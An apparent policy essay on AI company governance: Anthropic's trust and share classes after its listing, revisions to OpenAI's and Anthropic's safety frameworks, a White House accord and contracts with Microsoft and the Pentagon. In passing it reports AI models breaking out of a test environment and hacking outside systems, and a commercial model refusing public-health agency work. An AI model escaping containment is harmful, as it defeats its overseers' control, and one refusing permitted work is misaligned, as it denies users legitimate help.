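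Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, with no right to profits. The trust's power to elect and remove directors grew in stages and now covers four of the seven seats. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that the trust can renew without limit.

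At the time of the offering, the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They would be hard to bully, but none made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical knowledge will depend on what management and outside experts tell them.

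According to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits the trust with the power to stop company decisions, but it can do so at most indirectly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the likelier route. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and this presumably gives the trust time to act through the directors it elects.

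That route works only if the trust fills its seats. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left the board with three directors from the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. So for more than four months the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to, and no investor or manager had to do anything to cause this.

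*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, quotes the lawyers who explained the trust in 2023. They wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The company could enforce the trust, they wrote, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. If that still holds, the people who can enforce the trust are the ones it restrains, and with enough votes they can rewrite it. The public can do neither, and Anthropic has no parent charity for an attorney general to protect.

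The critique's title may go too far, because loops found nothing in the company's pre-offering charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes of stock. But the trust agreement, which would contain any way of dismantling the trust, was not public at the time, so outsiders could not judge how strong the restraint was.

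### What the share offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering and a private sale to seven technology companies together brought in about $117 billion after costs. The company now has five classes of stock, which separate voting rights from rights to profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
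| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Class F share is the largest change. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Under the old charter, common shareholders elected two directors, and outside investors holding preferred stock elected a third. Now the general vote fills all three seats, and the founders hold a majority of that vote. The offering therefore moved power on the board from investors to founders, while the trust kept its four seats.

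The founders can direct how their share votes only if most of them agree. Otherwise, Lichtenberg explains, it votes in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose this power once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once.

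This arrangement protects the founders from investors but not from the attraction of profit. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owned about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, and the seven together owned roughly 10 per cent of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, which would leave them together with about 2 per cent of the company but still a majority of the general vote. Each would still have around $4 billion in Anthropic shares, so a founder who delays a launch may personally lose money.

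Non-voting stock may also do little to restrain the suppliers. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, without a vote on general matters, but Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, though there is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to pressure it. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Even without pressure from suppliers, a long pause would cut the revenue Anthropic needs to pay those bills.

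The directors' duty to balance profit and purpose stayed the same, but many more people can now sue over it. Before the shares were listed, suing required a 2 per cent stake, worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected. Listing lowered the threshold to $2 million. Most investors who sue will probably want more profit, not more caution. They would find it hard to claim they had no warning. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), another Reuters story, quotes a passage telling them that Anthropic's decisions "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". The vagueness also helps a board that wants to put profit first, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the filing as giving the company "wiggle room".

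Listing on a stock exchange may also help safety, because investors in a public company can sue over misleading statements. A developer that tells the market about a safeguard and then secretly removes it risks a claim from investors with large losses and good lawyers. They would be suing over the drop in the share price, but the prospect of a suit still raises the expected cost of removing the safeguard secretly, though not of removing it openly.

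Anthropic's trustees must notify the board's nominating committee of new appointments in advance. KSL reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual requirement that members be independent. Management will therefore learn who its next overseers are before they take office, though the notice does not give it a veto.

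Under the other provision, employees' special shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate matters, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, they could do so by voting, whereas OpenAI's managers and staff had to threaten to resign to defeat its board in 2023.

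### The critics' statement and Anthropic's defence

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, co-published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also alleges that the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. About 430 people had signed by the following evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*).

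The signatories included Nobel laureates, legal scholars and several people who have warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. They also included Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development, and a co-founder of the rival developer xAI. A group this mixed can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing on what the company should do instead. The statement criticizes Anthropic's conduct, all of which took place while the company was a public benefit corporation. It does not mention the trust or the voting rights.

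Later that month, a spokesperson gave Anthropic's general defence to Nolan for an article about the company's split with safety researchers. The spokesperson said that Anthropic had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. This explains why a worried company might want to compete at the frontier, but it does not address whether the pledges became weaker, which is the part of the charge that a reader could check.

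Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, took a less hostile position before the offering, writing that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The trust provides some such machinery by influencing who sits on the board, but nothing in it obliges the directors to review a particular safeguard before management removes it.

### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Sceptics think these structures can hardly matter. They argue that frontier models cost so much to train that only a few technology companies and very large investors can pay for them. These backers will avoid a developer that might shelve a finished model on principle, because they can take their money and chips to a less scrupulous rival. On this view, a protective structure survives only while nobody loses much by it. If someone does, the staff and computing power can move to a new company. OpenAI's history fits this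 well. Its board gave way within days of using its main power, and the company dropped its profit caps when investors wanted them gone.

Investors evidently will fund an AI developer they cannot control, which weakens the sceptics' case. They put more than $100 billion into Anthropic's offering and accepted almost no influence, though the company had told them it might put its mission ahead of their returns. This was not very unusual, and Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41 per cent of US share offerings in 2025 had more than one class of stock. But investors may have expected Anthropic's founders to pursue growth anyway. According to Mowshowitz, the company's filing presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan, and the company will not adopt most of its own proposals for slowing down unless the whole industry does.

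A legal structure that restrains a company should also lead it to make decisions that an ordinary company would not. Anthropic's filing, as described by Ya Libnan, includes some possible examples. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators even though they were commercially attractive. Later in November, it announced that it was delaying the training of its next model. These choices may well have cost it money. But not developing image generators also saved scarce computing power for other work, and founders with firm control of an ordinary company could have made all of these decisions. There is no sign that the trust or its directors overruled management in any of them.

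The clearest case of a legal structure changing a company's decision is OpenAI's retreat in May 2025 from its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Managers wanted the change and investors stood to gain from it, but the nonprofit kept its power over the board because two attorneys general had the authority to object. They did not own shares in OpenAI, depend on its staff or risk their jobs by annoying its investors. The directors who dismissed Altman had more direct power over the company, but they needed its employees to stay.

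The position of Anthropic's trustees is closer to that of the directors. Their four directors could lawfully dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, over a safeguard. But Amodei and the other founders would still control the general vote, and many of the company's more than 5,000 employees own stock whose price would probably fall. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own Anthropic shares and have the chips and money to hire anyone who left with Amodei.

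## Do voluntary safety commitments survive commercial pressure?

A director who wanted to dismiss a chief executive over a safeguard would first need a written promise to cite, and safety frameworks contain such promises. But the companies write these frameworks themselves, apply them to their own models and can amend them. A framework's strength therefore depends on who inside the company controls each of these steps and on what the company does when keeping its promises costs money.

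### From a danger threshold to a safeguard

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). Each has a High and a Critical threshold.

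A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its use. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get from it. Each test has a preset score which, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff send the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a slower study, such as a laboratory trial.

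If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must protect the model's weights and put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. Staff write a second report that lists a safeguard for each way the harm could happen and estimates how well it works. The committee then recommends either releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

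OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves room for judgement at every step. Test scores inform the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold but do not settle it, and OpenAI gives no figure for how small the remaining risk has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it lacks such a standard. It also points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. A High finding on self-improvement requires only tighter security. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody knows how to turn a test score into the probability of an attack. But it lets managers in a hurry follow the procedure faithfully and still reach the answer they wanted.

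The promise about Critical models is the strictest and the least developed. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards such a model would need, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It will therefore set the requirements when it knows much more about what they would cost the company.

### Who can change the rules

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group and makes the final decision on every release. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so management can decide without it. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

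The chief executive also decides on amendments to the framework, after the group makes a recommendation. If a threshold would block a launch, the chief executive can accept the remaining risk or change the threshold without breaking the framework. The main checks on this power are the board and, since the recapitalisation, the nonprofit committee that can halt a release. Some laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI has already been accused of breaking its own.

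The 2025 revision tightened some commitments and loosened others. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate tracked category and introduced the two reports described above. It removed persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, from the tracked categories because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would address the risk through its usage rules. According to Fortune (2025), this made mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI also moved a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own to a list of topics for further research, because it considered its understanding of the threat too immature.

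OpenAI published a log of these changes and gave reasons for most of them, which is much better than replacing the file without notice. But readers still cannot tell from the log whether any model the company was about to release would have failed under the old rules.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The most disputed addition to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI presents the clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* as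 a response to changes in frontier AI development.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If a rival's unprotected model will help anyone make a weapon, a filter on OpenAI's model may only send would-be attackers elsewhere, while legitimate users still have requests wrongly refused. The point is fair, but it assumes that attackers know about the other model, that it is as capable as OpenAI's, and that it will remain available. A rival might fix its model within weeks, and OpenAI would then have weakened its safeguards for nothing.

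The clause could also lower standards across the industry. Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 10, three developers score 8, and a newcomer releases a dangerous model with a score of 3. If all three developers have a clause like OpenAI's, each can drop to 4 and still be more protective than the newcomer. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company judges only the risk added by its own change, and three increases that each look negligible may add up to a significant one.

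OpenAI's three conditions may also matter less than they seem to. The Safety Advisory Group already takes into account the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient in an ordinary case. A careless rival can therefore influence the decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or making the public announcement it requires.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The May 2025 version still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The policy was built around AI Safety Levels, packages of protections that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections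 in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. A footnote in the 2025 text let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act. OpenAI's clause on rivals was therefore less new than some of its critics suggested.

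On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Kim (2026), in *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul*, identifies three changes. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals that outsiders can measure it against. It also publishes risk reports, which outside reviewers must examine in certain circumstances. The evaluator METR has already harshly criticized one of these reports. The first chapter of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) consists of recommendations for the industry, and an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors" makes the company's willingness to delay depend on its position relative to competitors.

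Anthropic (2026) said the revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. According to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's reasons were that the capability thresholds were less clear than expected, regulation was moving slowly, and one company could hardly meet the requirements of the highest safety levels alone.

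Blurry thresholds are a finding about the tests that any honest company would have to respond to, but it could respond by acting earlier, while a result was still ambiguous. The other two reasons concern the disadvantage of keeping the promise when no other company makes it, which is the situation the promise was meant for. A pledge to pause constrains a company only when its safeguards aren't ready on time, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge on the ground that this might one day happen.

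There is still a serious argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops alone, the less careful ones set the pace, and the public may end up worse off. An unconditional pause also gives rivals no reason to stop, since they gain from it whatever they do. A company that offers to stop if its rivals do gives them some reason, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain this kind of mutual restraint when each can see what the others are doing. But the offer has to be precise enough for a rival to accept, and a recommendation to the industry in general does not specify what Google or OpenAI would have to do before Anthropic would slow down.

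The *MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken its pause commitment, but "quietly" is inaccurate for at least version 3.0, which the company announced and explained on the day it took effect.

Later changes have been harder to follow. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions in the 29 months up to and including version 3.0, then four more in less than five months, by 8 July 2026. Small corrections may account for most of these, and a company that learns quickly should update its rules. But an employee or journalist who wants to know what Anthropic promised on a particular day now has nine versions to compare.

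### Counting the promises that companies keep

Companies' frameworks show what they have promised but not how often they keep those promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for an earlier set of pledges. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments, including testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. The researchers broke each commitment into specific items and scored every company on what it had publicly disclosed about them.

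OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so they are an indirect guide to conduct. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, and there are good reasons not to publish details that could help attackers. A company that writes well about its practices can also score higher than it deserves, so OpenAI could rank first even if its critics are right about the substance of its framework. The zeros are still informative, because they mean that outsiders could not check whether these companies had kept a public promise they made to the government two years earlier.

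### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

A framework also needs people to run the tests and write the reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the closure came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and that the company described the change as streamlining ahead of its share offering.

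OpenAI denied it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. In both, separate people are in charge of separate dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. This matters for dangers that span several subjects, such as a model whose hacking skills would let it get round the controls meant to stop it helping with biological weapons. One team that sees every risk is more likely to notice such a danger than several specialists inside teams that also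 have products to ship. But specialists who sit with the engineers may hear about problems sooner, and OpenAI says one person leads them all.

The reorganisation may not have broken any promise. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI gave duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board, but did not commit to keeping a preparedness team or to a minimum number of staff for it. A company can therefore weaken its framework without changing the text, by moving or overloading the people who do the work, and no changelog would record the change.

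### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken into outside systems, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

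The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and that keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
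3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is a sensible design, and banks use something similar. It might have shortened the two months that OpenAI took to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic. But the accord sets no danger thresholds and requires no safeguards. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends, so a developer that lowered its own standard would still pass if it met the lower one.

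The accord also provides no penalty for breaking it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", said that about ten people would watch over it, and promised to name someone to oversee it. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as all that was needed.

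Companies may feel some pressure to keep a promise to a president even without a legal penalty, because the federal government buys AI, licenses chip exports and can cause them problems in many other ways. But nothing ties these powers to a breach of the accord, and on the day of the signing Trump promised not to support guardrails or other limits on AI development. An executive would have good reason to think that the president would object more to slower development than to a skipped audit.

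The accord has since acquired dates. The administration's AI task force met the six companies and set a deadline for appointing auditors, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadline as 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Missing a date brings no fine, but everyone can see it, which makes it harder for a company to do nothing. It is much less clear what counts as meeting the date. The accord does not define independence, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a giant loophole. (Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if it were closed.)

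### Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, late November 2026) announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

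Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January and moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, so that its models more reliably behave as intended. He called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

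The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research and development continue during the delay, and pretraining is only one source of capability gains. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

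Lifland's estimate shows how little the public gains when one company slows one part of its work. A six-week gap in a product line can still cost the company a great deal in sales, even if it hardly changes when the world reaches a dangerous level of AI. Amodei's stated purpose was to gain time for security and alignment work, and the delay could achieve that without postponing anything else. He also proposed a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone, which Lifland expects would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own 14 days are less than a quarter of the minimum he proposed.

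Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. The reassignment of staff is harder to explain as normal scheduling, and the release pause most visibly costs Anthropic money, because customers cannot pay for a model they cannot use. But Anthropic itself will decide when its filters are good enough.

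Amodei thinks restraint can also benefit a company. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. If he is right, the researchers Anthropic attracts offset part of what it loses through restraint, and this kind of caution is easier to sustain than the deterrence condition alone would suggest.

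The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's current leaders will give up some revenue for safety. It is much weaker evidence that written commitments constrain the company, because Amodei presents the delay as a new decision to adopt a higher standard, not as something the Responsible Scaling Policy required. The leaders could have chosen not to delay, and their successors may choose differently in a similar situation.

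### A halted launch and a less capable model

OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, the day before the accord. Altman said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". He also said OpenAI had delayed its share offering because it first had to be able to make confident safety decisions. By then, the company had been through months of embarrassing incidents. Basu reports that on the day of the accord the New York Times published an account of executives dismissing internal warnings before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. Another accident at that point might have hurt OpenAI more than a late launch, so halting the rollout may also have served its commercial interests.

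The Chinese developer Moonshot sacrificed some of the hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Security firms pay for such skills, and a lower score makes a model compare less well with its rivals.

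Moonshot had a particular reason to act during training. It published the model's weights in November, and its own filters do not reach the copies that other people run, whereas leaving material out of the training data affects every copy. Leaving material out is also difficult to reverse, because restoring the lost skill requires more training, while a manager can turn off a filter in an afternoon. However, anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power can attempt that training.

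The sacrifice was modest, however. The previous model scored 33 per cent, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept more than four fifths of the improvement it would otherwise have made, and Moonshot still published a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. No law or published threshold seems to have determined how much Moonshot gave up.

### Telling a justified revision from a retreat

Companies have to be able to revise their safety frameworks. The first ones date from 2023, when nobody had much experience testing for the dangers they cover, and if companies could not change them, they would by now be guarding against some of the wrong things. So the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic have changed theirs proves little about whether voluntary commitments survive commercial pressure.

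Judging a change to a safety commitment requires knowing the reason for it. A company might learn that a test overstates the danger, for instance because models that pass it cannot guide a novice through real laboratory work. It would then be right to raise the threshold even if it had no competitors. If it raises the threshold because a rival has launched, its own model is as dangerous as before, and the only change is that caution now puts the company at a greater commercial disadvantage. Anthropic based its February 2026 revision on both kinds of reason. OpenAI used neither when it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, relying instead on a definition of severe harm that it had written itself.

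An amendment is also easier to trust if a company makes it long before any model nears the threshold, rather than in the week of a launch. OpenAI's clause on rivals is better in this respect than its reputation suggests, because it sets conditions in advance and requires a public announcement. A company without such a clause can make the same change and describe it as something else.

Whenever a developer amends its framework, it could apply both the old and new rules to the next model it plans to release and publish the results. This comparison would be the most useful evidence, but neither company regularly publishes one. If the model passes under both sets of rules, the revision has not yet made the public less safe. If it passes only under the new rules, the developer should have to show what it has learned about the danger since it wrote the old ones. The comparison would take little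 extra work because the test results would already exist, though someone outside the company would have to confirm that the developer had not made the old rules look easier to meet than they were.

A similar check on Anthropic's delay will be possible in January. Amodei said the delay would last "at least" six weeks and tied it to better security and alignment. If those improvements are late, Anthropic will have treated its higher standard as a condition for training only if it keeps waiting for them instead of starting on schedule.

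## How can a contract with an investor or customer weaken a safeguard?

Anthropic's promises to its suppliers and customers partly determine whether it can keep waiting in January. Hardly anyone outside a company can enforce its safety framework, but a business partner can sue over a broken contract, withhold money or go elsewhere. When a framework and a contract conflict, managers have an obvious reason to honour the contract and amend the framework.

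### Terms that make caution expensive

Investors sometimes promise money on condition that the developer reaches a milestone by a certain date. This can give the developer a reason to skip a safety test, even if the investor has never heard of the test. Suppose a developer will receive $2 billion if its new model is on sale by 31 December, and can meet that date only by skipping the test. In the earlier example, skipping the test was worth $500 million, and a one-third chance of a $1.5 billion fine was enough to deter the developer. The milestone payment raises the gain to $2.5 billion, so even a certain fine of $1.5 billion would not be enough.

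According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI accepted a deadline under which it stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish converting its for-profit arm by the end of 2025. The deadline concerned the company's legal form, not a launch, but it gave Microsoft bargaining power because OpenAI needed its consent.

A contract to buy a minimum amount of computing power also makes it expensive to delay a new model. A developer that has agreed to buy $12 billion of computing a year pays $1 billion a month whether or not it has a new model to sell. If it paid only for what it used, a three-month delay could save it up to $3 billion. Under the minimum, it owes the full $3 billion, and any computing power it can't use for other work, such as serving existing customers or running safety tests, is wasted.

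Giving one distributor exclusive access can strengthen or weaken a safeguard. The developer cannot easily replace that distributor if it presses for looser filters, but the developer also has fewer places in which to protect its weights and keep its filters running.

Exemptions from a use policy are often reasonable. A security firm, for example, may need hacking tools to test its clients' defences. Exemptions become dangerous when the customer is so important that the developer cannot refuse its next request.

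Some contracts grant rights that end when a stated event occurs. This gives each party a financial interest in whether the event has happened. If the event is a model reaching some level of ability, that interest can influence a judgement that should depend on test results.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by October 2025 and held extensive rights to its technology, except for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI had publicly defined this as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had built such a system, and declaring that it had could end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare this too early.

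The clause had some merit as a safeguard, since it might have let OpenAI hold back a system of that power without owing it to its largest investor. But OpenAI stood to gain commercially from declaring AGI, and Microsoft from denying it, and neither motive had anything to do with safety. The definition was also a poor measure of danger, because a model could help a novice make a biological weapon long before it could do most office work.

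In a joint statement with Microsoft on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that would require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and now cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still last only until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

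The panel was an improvement because it took the final decision away from a company with money at stake. But the revision also let Microsoft keep its access to the models after AGI arrived, which removed the part of the clause that could have worked as a safeguard. The statement did not define "appropriate" guardrails or name anyone to judge them.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which added a possible competitor that already had access to OpenAI's models. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do this before a declaration of AGI, limits on computing power would apply. OpenAI described those limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they would not have constrained Microsoft immediately.

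OpenAI probably made these concessions partly because a $10 billion deadline was approaching. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies.

The rest of the clause lasted six months. Willison (2026) compared the companies' successive statements and found that in February 2026 they still said the AGI definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a capped total share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the clause was no longer in force.

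This is better than leaving billions of dollars dependent on the definition of AGI. Declaring AGI early no longer saves OpenAI money or costs Microsoft its share of revenue. But the companies did not replace the clause with a better trigger, such as one of the thresholds in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. There is no sign that OpenAI ever made a declaration for the expert panel to verify.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

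Microsoft wanted to keep its access to future models. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted fewer restrictions on a model it already had.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which was mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A version called Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Such exemptions are useful because the commercial model can refuse government work. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

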